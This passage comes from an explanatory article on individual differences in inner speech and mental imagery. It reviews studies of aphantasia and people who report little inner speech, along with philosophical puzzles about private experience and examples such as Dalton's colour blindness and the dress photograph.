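In the third task, participants alternated between adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. In some rounds a colour or a plus or minus sign showed which operation to use, but in the hardest round they had to remember which one they had just done. Earlier studies suggested that people keep track by talking to themselves.

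In the last task, participants had to say whether two black silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People are slower to tell two dogs apart than to tell a dog from a cat. If silent naming causes this delay, it should be smaller in people with less inner speech.

| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in order, out of 5: unrelated words | 4.19 | 3.69 |
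| Words recalled: similar spelling | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words recalled: similar sound | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct on rhymes with similar spelling | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct on rhymes with different spelling | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct on pairs that do not rhyme | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Correct sums when alternating from memory | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct on silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% |

People with less inner speech remembered fewer words and made more mistakes about rhymes, and both differences were statistically reliable. The groups did not differ reliably in the speed or accuracy of their arithmetic. Silhouettes of the same kind of animal also slowed both groups to the same extent. In Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head*, Lupyan suggested that people can keep track of the arithmetic in other ways, such as on their fingers.

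In the study, the group with less inner speech took about a tenth of a second longer on average to judge rhymes, but the statistical analysis found no reliable link between inner speech and speed. Later accounts of the study often mention that this group was slower.

After the testing, participants said whether they had talked out loud during the tasks. In the rhyme task, 23 people in one group and 21 in the other had named the pictures aloud. In the memory task, 10 people with more inner speech and 13 with less had spoken. Among those who spoke, people with less inner speech did about as well as people with more, but there was a gap between the groups among those who kept silent.

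This pattern is the study's best evidence that inner speech itself matters. A group that was just less careful, or generally worse with words, should also have done worse when speaking aloud. But the participants chose whether to speak, and the comparison in the memory task depends on 23 people. Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution about such results because the study was too small to measure them well. Telling some participants to speak and others to stay silent would be a stronger test.

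### Does anyone have no inner voice at all?

The study compared people who reported less inner speech with people who reported more, and many in the lower group said they had some. People could be invited to this group with an average score as high as 3.5, which is above the middle of the five-point scale. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the results as an original contribution but argues that they provide no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist who studies inner speech, made much the same point to Scientific American, saying that being in the bottom fifth on one scale is "by no means an absence of inner speech".

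Nedergaard and Lupyan had listed this limitation in their paper and proposed screening a larger group for people who report no inner speech at all. Lupyan has said they plan to recruit people with extremely low scores. Until someone tests such a group, the claim that some people have no inner voice depends mainly on their own reports.

Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?* raises the possibility that people who report having no inner voice do have inner speech but fail to notice it, or mistake it for something else, such as an image. It argues that a real absence should cause serious trouble with planning, memory and self-control, as patients report when a stroke takes away their inner voice. The comparison with stroke is not very good, because a stroke can damage much else, and the patient has not had a lifetime to develop other methods, as someone who never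 had an inner voice has. The article acknowledges that such people may have found ways to compensate.

The memory results suggest that sound played some part in how people with less inner speech remembered written words. If they had never turned the words into sounds, words that sound alike should have been no harder for them than unrelated words. But their average fell from 3.69 words when the words were unrelated to 3.02 when they sounded alike, nearly as large a drop as in the other group. Perhaps they had a little inner speech that they noticed, or perhaps their brains handled the sounds of words without any experience of a voice. Nedergaard and Lupyan say they cannot tell from their measurements whether the groups differ in processing or in awareness.

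Lupyan defends the self-reports partly by pointing out that people get similar scores when they repeat the questionnaire months later. This is weaker evidence than consistency in synaesthesia. A synaesthete has to reproduce dozens of separate colours, which is hard to do by accident, but someone who misunderstands a question about inner speech can misunderstand it the same way every time. The differences in memory and rhyming are better evidence because they do not depend on how people use the scale.

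### Interrupting people at random

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt thinks that people are bad at judging how often they talk to themselves. Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue* quotes him as saying that almost everybody "thinks they have inner speech all the time". His method, descriptive experience sampling, avoids asking for such a judgement:

1. The participant carries a beeper through ordinary life, and it goes off at random moments.
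2. At each beep, the participant notes down whatever was in experience just before it.
3. Interviewers go through the notes with the participant, usually within a day. They avoid suggesting an answer, so they would not ask "Were you talking to yourself?"
4. One interviewer writes a description of each moment, and the others correct it.
5. After several days of sampling, the researchers independently sort the moments into kinds of experience and compare their decisions.

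The frequency of inner speech is the share of sampled moments that contain it. Someone with inner speech in 6 of 24 moments has a frequency of 25%, which is close to the typical result. Individuals range from 0 to 100%. When people answered a questionnaire about what portion of their experience took various forms, including inner speech, the average answer for each form was between 35% and 69%.

People who have an inner voice also report wordless thoughts when their experience is sampled. In about 22% of samples, participants report a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. One woman was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, and experienced the whole question at once, without words or a picture of either vehicle. Most people may therefore have thoughts like Koski's wordless bubbles now and then without remarking on them.

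The gap between questionnaires and beeps may not all be error. Some questionnaires ask how often people talk to themselves in particular situations. A woman who always rehearses before a difficult phone call can truthfully answer "very often", even if only one beep in fifty comes while she is rehearsing. The interviews can also be inaccurate, because participants have to remember a moment from hours earlier and may leave out inner speech if it seems unimportant and nobody asks about it.

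In 2022 Hurlburt and colleagues also found almost no relation between how much inner speech people claimed on a questionnaire and how much they reported when beeped. If that is right, the questionnaire is poor even at showing who talks to themselves more. But the samples were very small. With 12 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.57. Scores on a different questionnaire, used by Nedergaard and Lupyan, did predict performance on two tasks, so that questionnaire must measure something relevant to handling words.

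Some people overestimate their inner speech, but this doesn't directly cast doubt on reports of having none, because those reports, if wrong, would be underestimates. Sampling could test whether someone has no inner speech at all, but it would take many beeps. Someone who has inner speech 10% of the time has about an 8% chance of having none at any of 24 beeps (0.9²⁴). For someone who has it 1% of the time, the chance is about 79%.

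## Why shared words fail to reveal different inner processes

People with and without mental images use the word "picture" in the same conversations, and nobody corrects either group. Lupyan and colleagues, whose 2023 article is the main statement of the problem, describe looking for such differences as a search for "unknown unknowns".

One might blame the privacy of experience, since nobody can look into another person's mind. But as Lupyan points out, people can compare notes by talking, and these differences are not hard to find once someone asks. The puzzle is why so much ordinary talk about picturing, hearing and remembering failed to bring them out. An explanation needs four premises:

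1. People learn words for inner processes from public signs, and others correct their use of those words by public signs.
2. People who differ inside can give the same public signs.
3. Each person therefore fits the word to their own case, and takes other people's use of it either as a metaphor or as a description of what everyone has.
4. Ordinary talk seldom includes a discriminating question, meaning one that people who differ inside would answer differently.

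If all four are true, a difference can stay unnoticed for a lifetime. But a chance remark can expose it, as happened when the children mentioned their coloured letters and were ridiculed.

### Learning a word from public signs

If a child calls a ripe tomato blue, her parents can correct her because they can see the tomato too. They can't correct her use of "picture" in the same way. Suppose her father says, "Picture your bedroom. Where is the bed?" He can correct her if she gets the location wrong, but if she rightly says "under the window," he assumes that she has pictured the room. She learns to call what she did "picturing," whether she saw the bed in her mind or just knew where it was.

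Adults can also explain one mental word with others. A child learns more from "It's like seeing, only fainter" than from the bedroom game, but only if she takes "seeing" literally. She also hears people use visual words figuratively, as when they say they see the point of an argument or look back on a year. Lupyan notes that "imagine" can mean forming an image or thinking about a hypothetical future, so someone without mental images can reasonably fail to realize that people sometimes mean forming an image.

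Some experiences are also harder to put into words. English has many words for how things look and sound, but few for thoughts without images or sounds. Most people who say they have no inner speech also report little imagery, and when Lupyan's team asked them what their thoughts were like, they tended to say things like "I think in ideas". Such a vague answer gives the listener little reason to suspect a difference.

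### The beetle in the box and the inverted spectrum

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes could contain different things, and some could be empty, but people would go on using the word in the same way. Wittgenstein concludes that the thing in the box plays no part in what the word means. Philosophers still dispute how far this applies to words like "pain". Explaining why shared words can hide inner differences requires only the weaker claim that using the word correctly does not show what is in the box.

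John Locke raised a similar problem about colour in 1689. Oxford University Press' *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* recounts that he asked what would follow if a violet produced in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. He didn't expect an easy answer, "because one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a version in which strawberries and ripe tomatoes give a person the experiences that grass and cucumbers give other people, and vice versa, but the person has still learned to call strawberries red.

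In the strongest form of the thought experiment, the inversion makes no difference to anything the person would say or do. The answer to every possible question then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the difference is undetectable in principle. It is unclear whether human colour vision would allow this. Marigold yellow is closer to white than violet is, so if a man's experiences of the two colours were swapped and nothing else changed, he should say that violet is closer to white. The philosopher Bernard Harrison first raised this sort of problem for undetectable inversion in 1967.

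An inversion that affects behaviour could still go unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explain that "behaviorally detectable" means detectable in principle. The people concerned might differ very slightly in how they sort coloured chips without anyone ever finding out.

Specific questions can reveal differences in mental images, inner speech and coloured letters, but people had not detected them. In Wittgenstein's story, nobody can look into another person's box, but the owners can ask each other how many legs their beetles have. Someone with an empty box would soon have trouble answering. Galton's scientists had the same trouble when he asked them about the brightness and colour of the breakfast table they were picturing.

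### The same words for different experiences

Geurts's (2023) master's thesis in philosophy, *Why folk-psychology is not about the mind*, comes close to the four-premise argument. In its example, two philosophers in an office hear a garbage truck outside. One has an image of the truck driving past, and the other says to herself, "That must be the garbage truck." Both can truthfully say they recognised it, and a colleague would have no reason to ask how.

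Geurts also discusses a real case from Hurlburt's sampling research. Peter, a man diagnosed with autism, had just got up from the breakfast table to go into the kitchen when his beeper went off. He said he was "thinking about going to the kitchen". The interviewers questioned him carefully and found no inner speech, no image of the kitchen and no wordless thought about it. They decided that by "thinking" he meant only that he was in the middle of going there. This is a single case, and the interviewers had to infer what he meant, but his sentence would have sounded normal to anyone at the table.

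Words for emotions may also hide differences. Some people in sampling studies never reported bodily sensations as part of an emotion, so they were sure they were angry without being aware of tense muscles or a racing heart. Other people feel anger in the chest or stomach. All of them can say "I'm angry", and others judge whether this is true by what has happened and how the speaker behaves.

Geurts goes too far in concluding from cases like these that everyday words for mental states do not track private experience. Geurts has seen people with and without imagery discover the difference in conversation, and both groups were surprised because they had assumed the words described experience. It is safer to conclude that people often mean to describe their experience, but that ordinary use of the words does not show whether they mean the same experience. Geurts objects, correctly, that nobody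 has literal pictures in their head, so everyone who talks of picturing is using a metaphor. But Ana's metaphor stands for something like seeing, and Ben's does not.

Experiments on compensation can test how people without mental images give the same signs as others, but one reason they do is selection. If people without images could not describe their own homes, their families would have noticed centuries ago, and there would be a common word for the condition, as there is for deafness. The differences that remain hidden are the ones that everyday tasks don't reveal. Geurts sees that this makes the case awkward to argue, because clear effects on performance would be good evidence of a real difference but would also have made it hard to miss.

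### Judging other minds by one's own

In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James warned against the "psychologist's fallacy", his name for psychologists confusing their own standpoint with that of the mind they are describing. For example, a psychologist who knows that lemonade contains lemon and sugar may assume that a child drinking it notices two separate tastes. People now often use James's phrase for the broader habit of judging other minds by one's own. James also criticised that habit in his chapter on imagination. He wrote that philosophers had until recently supposed there was one typical human mind, but that Galton's findings and others like them had shown there were "imaginations, not 'the Imagination'".

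Alexander (2009), in *Generalizing From One Example*, calls this habit the typical mind fallacy, a term he credits to his former professor David Berman. For example, Alexander and his housemate each mistook a difference in how their minds worked for a character flaw. He couldn't sleep or study when there was noise, and she told him he was oversensitive. She kept complaining that he left things out of place, and he told her to mellow out. It hadn't occurred to him that she might need tidiness as much as he needed quiet.

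Berman also suggested that philosophers who deny that conscious experience exists may have less of it. Alexander reports the idea without offering a test, and those philosophers may instead have been persuaded by an argument. It can become too easy to explain any disagreement by saying that people's minds must differ.

Generalising from one's own case can be rational. Suppose Ana knows nothing about how common mental images are, and considers every proportion from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her own case is one observation in favour of images, so by a standard rule of probability she should now give a probability of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two-thirds, that the next person has them. Ben should give the same probability that the next person is like him. But they would be wrong to treat two-thirds as certainty and interpret whatever other people say to fit that assumption.

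If 4% of people have little or no imagery, Ana's assumption is right for 96 of every 100 people she meets, while Ben's is right for only four. But Ben is corrected hardly more than Ana is, because he has another explanation for what the other 96 say.

That explanation is often that they are speaking figuratively, but it can take other forms. Lupyan describes people with severely deficient autobiographical memory, who may know that they went to Italy five years ago but can't relive any of the trip. Susie McKinnon, one of the first known cases, had noticed that other people told detailed stories about their past, but wrongly assumed they "were just making up the details to entertain people".

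Lupyan and colleagues found a similar habit in people who had never thought about the subject. They asked survey participants what they saw with their eyes closed and what they thought other people saw, and participants tended to assume that others saw the same thing. Lupyan reports elsewhere that about one in ten people see colourful patterns or something like the static on an untuned television, rather than the usual dark grey.

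Researchers can make the same mistake. In *The Visualizer's Fallacy*, Scholz criticises those who think people with aphantasia must have images after all because they succeed at imagery tasks. He traces this view to the false belief that such tasks require images. A researcher who uses images to do the tasks may find it hard to see how else anyone could do them.

Most evidence that people who lack an experience mistake descriptions of it for metaphor comes from people who were astonished enough by their mistake to write about it. This evidence shows that the misunderstanding happens, but not how often.

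### Asking oneself in the same words

Ben cannot discover the difference just by looking into his own mind. If he asks himself "Can I picture the table?", he uses "picture" as he always has, so he answers yes. To notice that something is missing, he would need to know what other people experience when they picture a table.

Unnsteinsson (2022), in *The social epistemology of introspection*, argues that introspection is closer to conversation than it seems. On this account, introspection usually has four steps: a person likes Bach, detects that mental state, judges that they like Bach, and as a result believes it. The paper argues that the judgement is an act of telling oneself something, and that it uses the same mental mechanism as telling someone else. If so, the biases that affect what people tell each other also affect what they tell themselves. For example, a woman who wants to join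 a prestigious Bach club may persuade herself, as well as her neighbours, that she loves the music.

One of these biases could help explain why the differences stay hidden. A speaker can protect a claim by warning listeners in advance that any contrary evidence will be misleading, and Unnsteinsson argues that people can do this to themselves. Someone who has decided that the "mind's eye" is a figure of speech does something similar. Whenever a friend mentions seeing something in her head, he assumes she is speaking figuratively, so even a hundred such remarks need not make him doubt his view.

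Unnsteinsson's argument is about attitudes such as beliefs and tastes, and may apply less well to images. Having a vivid image of a beach does not seem to require telling oneself anything. Most people also have no stake in whether they have images, though they might have one in liking Bach. Lupyan points out, however, that if art schools admitted only applicants with vivid imagery, many applicants would say they had it.

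### Rarity does not explain the silence

If 3% of people have no mental images, someone who knows 30 people probably knows at least one person without them. The chance that all 30 have images is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, so the chance that at least one has none is about 60%. The table repeats the calculation with the pooled figures from Wright and colleagues for no images at all (0.9%) and for absent or very faint images (4.2%).

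| Share of population | Chance of at least one among 30 people | Among 100 | Among 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 24% | 60% | 74% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| 4.2% | 72% | 99% | More than 99% |

The calculation treats acquaintances as a random sample, but relatives and colleagues may resemble each other, as they did in Ross's case. Some circles will contain several cases and others none. Still, almost anyone who meets a few hundred people in a lifetime will know someone without mental images.

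Rarity is an even worse explanation from Ben's side. If meeting someone different were enough, he would have found out as a child.

### Questions that separate people

In the invented example of Ana and Ben, saying "I can picture it" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so a listener who starts out 97% sure that the speaker has images ends up about 97.2% sure.

Hearing the same person say "picture" many times adds almost no evidence about their inner process, because someone who takes the word to mean "know" will use it that way every time.

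Suppose the listener asks how bright the image is compared with the real table. In another invented example, 90 in 100 people with images name some level of brightness, and the other 10 say that there is nothing there to be bright. Among 100 people without images, 90 say that there is nothing there to be bright, and 10 name a brightness, perhaps because they remember a sunny morning. The reply "there is nothing there to be bright" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of no imagery.

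One such reply would not be conclusive. If 3% of people have no mental images, it would raise the odds that the speaker is one of them from 3:97 to 27:97, a probability of about 22%. A second such reply, to an independent question and also nine times as likely from someone without images, would raise the probability to about 71%. The two replies together would be much stronger evidence than years of hearing someone say "I can picture it".

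Whether a question reveals the difference between Ana and Ben depends heavily on its wording. Both would answer "blue" to "What colour was the cup?" because both know that it was blue. Asking "Do you see the blue now, or do you only know that it was blue?" would distinguish them, because it includes both possibilities. Few people would think to ask this unless they already suspected that the answer might vary.

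Suppose someone without mental images has 100 conversations a year that touch on picturing things, and one in 5,000 of these includes a question that would expose the difference. After 30 years and 3,000 conversations, the chance that nobody has asked such a question is (4,999 / 5,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%, and after 60 years it is still about 30%. With these made-up figures, the difference could go unnoticed for decades even if people talk about the subject every few days.

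### The photograph of a dress

A difference can also stay hidden when the words are unambiguous. On 26 February 2015, Cates Holderness of the website BuzzFeed posted a photograph of a blue and black dress and asked readers to settle an argument about its colours. Lupyan recounts that about two-thirds of people saw white and gold, and the rest saw blue and black. Some readers accused others of trolling or told them to get their eyes checked.

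People disagreed about the colours because the photograph left the lighting unclear. The visual system corrects for the colour of the light falling on an object, which is why a white shirt looks white both indoors and outdoors. People whose visual systems corrected for warm indoor light saw blue and black, and those whose visual systems corrected for daylight saw white and gold. The time people usually wake up seems to predict which colours they see, perhaps because night owls spend more time in artificial light.

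People used "white", "gold", "blue" and "black" literally, and everyone was looking at the same picture. Asking "What colours do you see?" revealed the difference at once, but Lupyan writes that even vision scientists hadn't known about it until then.

People's visual systems already made different assumptions about light before this photograph was taken, but the difference had stayed hidden because most scenes contain enough clues to the light for everyone to agree on the colours. People had been asking each other about colours all their lives, but seldom about an image in which their answers would differ.

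Lupyan and colleagues suggest that some environments hide the links between experience and behaviour, while others reveal them. In a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, Lupyan compared hidden differences to cryptic genetic variation, which has no visible effect until conditions change. The photograph and Galton's survey were both changes of this kind.

### Dalton and the geranium

The English chemist John Dalton was about 26 when he discovered that he was colour-blind. He had long thought that people named some colours badly, though he seldom said so. The pink flowers of a geranium looked sky-blue to him by day. One evening in 1792, they looked almost yellow by candlelight, with a tinge of red. Candlelight contains little blue, so the part of the flowers' colour that he saw best by day was mostly missing.

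Dalton assumed everyone would see the change. But when he asked the people around him, only his brother did, according to Zientzia.eus' *The Dalton Daltonism*. Dalton concluded that his vision was unlike other people's and described it in *Extraordinary Facts Relating to the Vision of Colours* (1794).

He had not learned this from colour names, although they have public standards. Like everyone else, he had learned to call the sky blue and grass green, and when other people's names for a colour seemed wrong to him, he could blame the names. Asking people whether the flower had changed colour avoided this problem, because they could answer without agreeing on what to call either colour.

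Learning that he was colour-blind did not change what Dalton saw. Carpenter (1883), in *Color Blindness*, tells how Dalton, a Quaker whose religion forbade scarlet, wore the scarlet gown of an Oxford doctor in the streets for several days. When someone asked him its colour, he pointed to some evergreens and said they were alike. He had known about his colour blindness for about forty years by then. Carpenter told the story long after Dalton's death, so some details may be embellished.

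Someone can describe an unusual experience accurately without knowing what causes it. Dalton correctly reported that he saw colours differently, but he thought this was because the fluid in his eyes was tinted blue, and he asked for them to be examined after his death. *What colour are your eyes?* reports that the fluid was perfectly clear. Scientists later extracted DNA from the preserved tissue and found that he had lacked the pigment for medium wavelengths of light.

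### Different words for the same experience

People can also make the opposite mistake of using different words for similar experiences. According to the first explanation in Phillips's review, idiosyncratic reporting, Ana and Ben do this. If so, a question that seems to reveal a difference in experience may only reveal a difference in how people talk.

Reports about dreams may be an example. Lupyan notes that only about 9% of people in a 1958 study by Fernando Tapia and colleagues said their dreams contained colour. About ten years later, a large majority in other surveys said theirs did. Schwitzgebel thinks it more likely that at least some people were badly wrong about their dreams than that black-and-white films and television changed what they dreamed. When people can't tell what their dreams were like, they may give whatever answer seems reasonable, and in the 1950s the common view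 was that dreams lack colour. If so, people had the same kind of dreams but described them differently.

Rating scales make this problem worse because people have no shared standard for the numbers. Two thermometers can be checked in the same melting ice, but two people can't check their ratings against the same mental image. Suppose two women have the same imagery. One compares it with what she sees with her eyes open and answers 3 to all 16 items of the VVIQ. The other compares it with the faint images she has when she is tired and answers 4. They score 48 and 64. Two people who both score 48 may also have very different images.

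Differences in how people use a rating scale can hide a real connection between imagery and ability. Suppose vividness has a true correlation of 0.4 with performance on a memory test, but only half of the variation in vividness ratings reflects vividness and the rest comes from how people use the scale. The observed correlation would then be about 0.4 × √0.5, or 0.28, which a small study could easily miss.

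The ends of the scale are somewhat more reliable than the middle. The top refers to normal vision, which most people can use as a comparison, and the bottom is labelled "no image at all". But someone with a very faint image may choose the bottom because she doesn't count it as an image, and Phillips argues that people with aphantasia often have some imagery that the standard questions miss.

Lupyan argues that there is no better evidence of a feeling than the person's own word. If a colleague says she feels cold in a room at 22°C, measuring her skin temperature can't prove her wrong, and her word is a good reason to believe her. But if she rates her coldness one point higher than a man rates his, that isn't a good reason to think she feels colder than he does, because they may use the numbers differently.

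Someone who loses their mental imagery, as MX did, can avoid much of this problem because they use the same words, learned in the same way, to describe their experience before and after the loss.

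## Equal performance by different means in people without imagery

People who have never had mental images can't compare their experience with an earlier one, so their reports leave three possibilities open. Ben's experience may differ from Ana's, he may do the same tasks by another procedure, or he may only use words differently. Quanta Magazine's *What happens in a mind that can't see mental images* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Rebecca Keogh on the third possibility, that people may all experience the same apple and be "just describing it differently". Keogh and her doctoral supervisor, Joel Pearson, set out to test this without relying on people's ratings of how vivid their images were.

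### Three measures without a vividness rating

If one eye sees red horizontal stripes and the other sees blue vertical ones, the person usually sees only one of the patterns for a while. This is called binocular rivalry, and imagining one pattern beforehand makes the person more likely to see that one. *Why indecisive trials matter* (Monzel, Scholz and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical trial. A letter on the screen indicates which pattern to imagine. Six seconds later both patterns appear for three-quarters of a second, and the participant says which one stood out. The score is the share of trials in which the imagined pattern stood out, so 50% means imagining had no effect.

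In *The blind mind*, Keogh and Pearson (2018) gave this kind of test to 15 people who said they had no mental images, and found almost no effect of imagining. They later got the same result with more than 50 people in *Revisiting the blind mind*. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* gives scores for another 30 people. In that study, people with imagery saw the pattern they had imagined in 61.3% of trials, compared with 52.6% for people with aphantasia, whose score was not reliably different from chance.

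Participants in these tests still have to report what they see, but describing stripes on a screen is a more ordinary task than rating a mental image. Some trials show both eyes the same pattern, to catch anyone who simply names whatever they were told to imagine. Neither group of the 30 participants did this.

The test separates groups much better than individuals. Scores among people with imagery varied so widely that, if they follow a bell curve, about one in five of them should score 50% or less. On the same assumption, a score of exactly 50% is about 3.4 times as likely from someone with aphantasia as from someone with imagery. That score would raise the probability that a randomly chosen person has aphantasia from 4% to about 12%. The scores also correlate only weakly with vividness ratings. Monzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 when they pooled earlier studies, some of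 which had found no relation.

Pupil size can be measured without relying on self-report. Pupils shrink in bright light, and Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, tested whether they also shrink in response to imagined light. Participants looked at one or four triangles, either bright or dark, for five seconds. A black screen followed for eight seconds so that any after-image could fade. Then a plain grey screen appeared, and participants imagined the triangles when they heard two beeps. The grey was always the same, so the light entering the eye could not explain any difference in pupil size.

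Kay and colleagues found that, among 42 people from the general population, pupils were smaller when participants imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. The difference was larger on trials that participants rated as more vivid. The 18 people with aphantasia showed no reliable difference as a group. Eleven of them (61%) showed no difference in the expected direction, compared with four of the 42 (about 10%), so this result was roughly six times as common in the aphantasia group.

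The aphantasic group's pupils responded normally to the real triangles, which suggests that their pupils were not sluggish. Their pupils were also wider when they tried to imagine four triangles than when they tried to imagine one. Pupils tend to widen during harder mental work, so this suggests that the group was trying.

Two details weaken the result a little. Kay and colleagues included people with aphantasia only if they scored below 65% on the rivalry test, so the two tests are not fully independent. The groups also differed in age. When the researchers adjusted for age, the difference between the groups was still statistically significant, but the evidence for it was much weaker (p = 0.033).

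The third measure is skin conductance, which rises with strong emotion. Big Think describes an experiment by Marcus Wicken and colleagues with 22 people with aphantasia and 24 with typical imagery. Participants sat alone in a darkened room and read stories in short phrases, each shown for two seconds. In one story, the reader is in the water at a beach, then sees a dark flash in the waves and people pointing from the sand. Conductance rose in people with imagery but, as Phillips reports, stayed essentially flat in people with aphantasia. The researchers excluded trials in which participants could not summarise the story afterwards, so careless reading does not explain the flat response. Frightening pictures affected both groups alike, according to Scimex's *Imagine your worst nightmare*, so people with aphantasia were not simply harder to scare.

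This is the least direct of the three measures, because a thought can be frightening without a mental image. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* concludes from an experiment with aphantasic participants that people can unlearn a fear by thinking about the feared thing without picturing it.

Differences in wording do not easily explain any of these three results. If a man is unusually strict about what he calls an image, his pupils should still respond when he imagines a bright light.

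### The same score with different errors

These measures suggest that Ben lacks something Ana has, but they don't show how he manages tasks that seem to need it. Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2021) studied this in *Visual working memory in aphantasia*, using tests of working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. In one test, participants saw a striped patch and had to remember the angle of its stripes. The 21 people with aphantasia could hold as much in mind as the comparison group, whether patterns, numbers or locations.

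However, the two groups described different strategies. People with aphantasia gave lower ratings to a statement that they had tried to imagine the patterns until the test image appeared. Phillips suggests that they may have remembered an angle by a label such as "two o'clock" or "60 degrees".

Their errors supported this account. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones, a pattern called the oblique effect. Researchers think this happens because the early visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, is better tuned to vertical and horizontal lines, as *The oblique effect in visual working memory is enhanced by distraction* explains. Someone who holds the stripes in mind as an image should therefore remember slanted stripes less accurately, but someone who remembers the words "two o'clock" might not. Keogh and colleagues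 found no significant oblique effect in the people with aphantasia.

Errors can reveal a person's strategy when the total score does not. In an invented example, a woman who uses images and a man who uses labels each try to remember 100 angles, half close to vertical or horizontal and half slanted.

| Strategy | Correct out of 50, near vertical or horizontal | Correct out of 50, slanted | Total |
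|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Labels | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Suppose that people who use images typically get 90% of the first kind right and 70% of the second, while people who use labels get 80% of both. A total of 80 is then almost equally likely from either group, so it can't reliably show which strategy someone used. But a score of 45 on the first kind and 35 on the second is about 26 times as likely from someone using images as from someone using labels.

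A total score combines easy and hard items, so different patterns of right and wrong answers can produce the same total. A person's strategy determines which items are hard, so the pattern of errors can reveal the strategy, as the column adder's mistakes revealed his method.

A missing effect is weaker evidence than a positive sign of another strategy. With only 21 people, a small oblique effect could have gone undetected. It would be more convincing to find that they were most accurate at steps of 30 degrees and least accurate halfway between, as they should be if they used clock positions. Keogh and colleagues also did not match the groups for age and intelligence in every task. They did find one positive sign, a strong correlation between visual and number memory that was present only in people with aphantasia. We would expect this if they used one method, such as silent words, for both.

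Interfering with a strategy can also reveal it. Keogh and Pearson (2011), in *Mental Imagery and Visual Working Memory*, changed the brightness of the background during a memory task. This made people with strong imagery worse at remembering patterns, but not strings of numbers. People with weak imagery were unaffected. MX, the surveyor who lost his mental imagery, did worse on a spatial memory task when he had to keep saying "the" aloud, but not when he had to tap out a pattern. Phillips notes that most people are affected the other way round, which suggests MX was using words.

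### Turning shapes in the mind

In a mental rotation task, people decide whether two drawings show the same three-dimensional shape from different angles. The further one shape is turned from the other, the longer they take, as if they were turning it in their minds at a steady speed.

MX was as accurate at comparing rotated shapes as ten men of similar age and occupation, but his response times had a different pattern. They increased with rotation up to about 40 degrees and were then nearly flat up to 160, according to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*. He said he compared the angles between parts of the objects, which takes about as long however far the shape has turned. His account is consistent with both his accuracy and his response times.

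Most people with aphantasia don't show this pattern. In a 2022 study by Zoë Pounder and colleagues, which Phillips reviews, their response times rose with the angle much as other people's did, though those with the lowest possible vividness score were slower. Even MX seems to have used more than one method. In a later experiment with rotated letters, his response times were normal, and his brain produced an electrical signal that usually accompanies mental rotation, except when the letters were mirror images.

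A normal pattern of response times does not show that someone is secretly using mental pictures. People blind from birth also take longer when the angle is larger, presumably because they imagine turning the object by touch. Monzel and colleagues cite Kay and colleagues' 2024 study of mental rotation to support the idea that people with aphantasia use analytic or body-based strategies.

### Looking for a cost

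Participants in the 2021 memory study saw each pattern for at least a second, long enough to label it in words, such as "two o'clock". Knight and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2022. They showed a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with another image, and asked for the angle nine seconds later. In half of the trials, people also memorised a sequence of dots in a grid during the wait. The aphantasic participants all had the lowest possible vividness score, yet Knight and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the comparison group.

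Knight, Milton and Zeman (2026), in *Aphantasia and visual working memory*, again found no direct evidence of impairment, either in behaviour or in how accurately a computer program could classify brain activity. A practised person might still be able to name an angle in a quarter of a second.

In contrast, *Mental Imagery abilities affect visual working memory performance*, a 2025 preprint, reports that people with aphantasia did significantly worse in both of its experiments. In the first, participants had to spot which item had changed in a display of coloured squares or complex fractal patterns. In the second, they had to remember real words, pronounceable made-up words and unpronounceable made-up words. Vividness scores predicted performance for every kind of item.

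People with aphantasia were just as far behind on colours and words as on fractals. If they had been replacing images with labels, they should have been closer to normal on items that are easy to label. The preprint treats the deficit as direct evidence that imagery plays a critical role in visual working memory, but it would also fit a general difference between the groups, such as in attention or motivation.

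*Visual working memory performance in aphantasia* describes a woman who did worse than others only on the trials that required the most precision, where a rough label would not be enough. The need for precision may explain her results, but it doesn't explain why the people in the preprint had trouble with coloured squares.

Longer-term memory is harder to assess because people can choose how much to report. In a 2021 study by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people with aphantasia drew fewer objects than other participants when drawing a photograph from memory. They were also much less likely to add objects that had not been in the photograph, and they placed the objects they drew just as accurately. Phillips points out that people with equally good memory would produce the same pattern if they drew only what they were sure of.

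### Brain activity without an image

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, looked for activity in the primary visual cortex that might show whether people with aphantasia produce images without experiencing them. Matson (2025), in *Mind blindness decoded*, reports that the study included 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery. A scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen in their brains while they either looked at coloured stripes or tried to imagine them.

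The researchers used a method called decoding. They trained a computer program on some trials to match patterns of brain activity to the stripes, then tested whether it could identify the stripes from brain activity in other trials. If it does better than chance, the activity contains information about the stripes. The program identified imagined stripes equally well in both groups.

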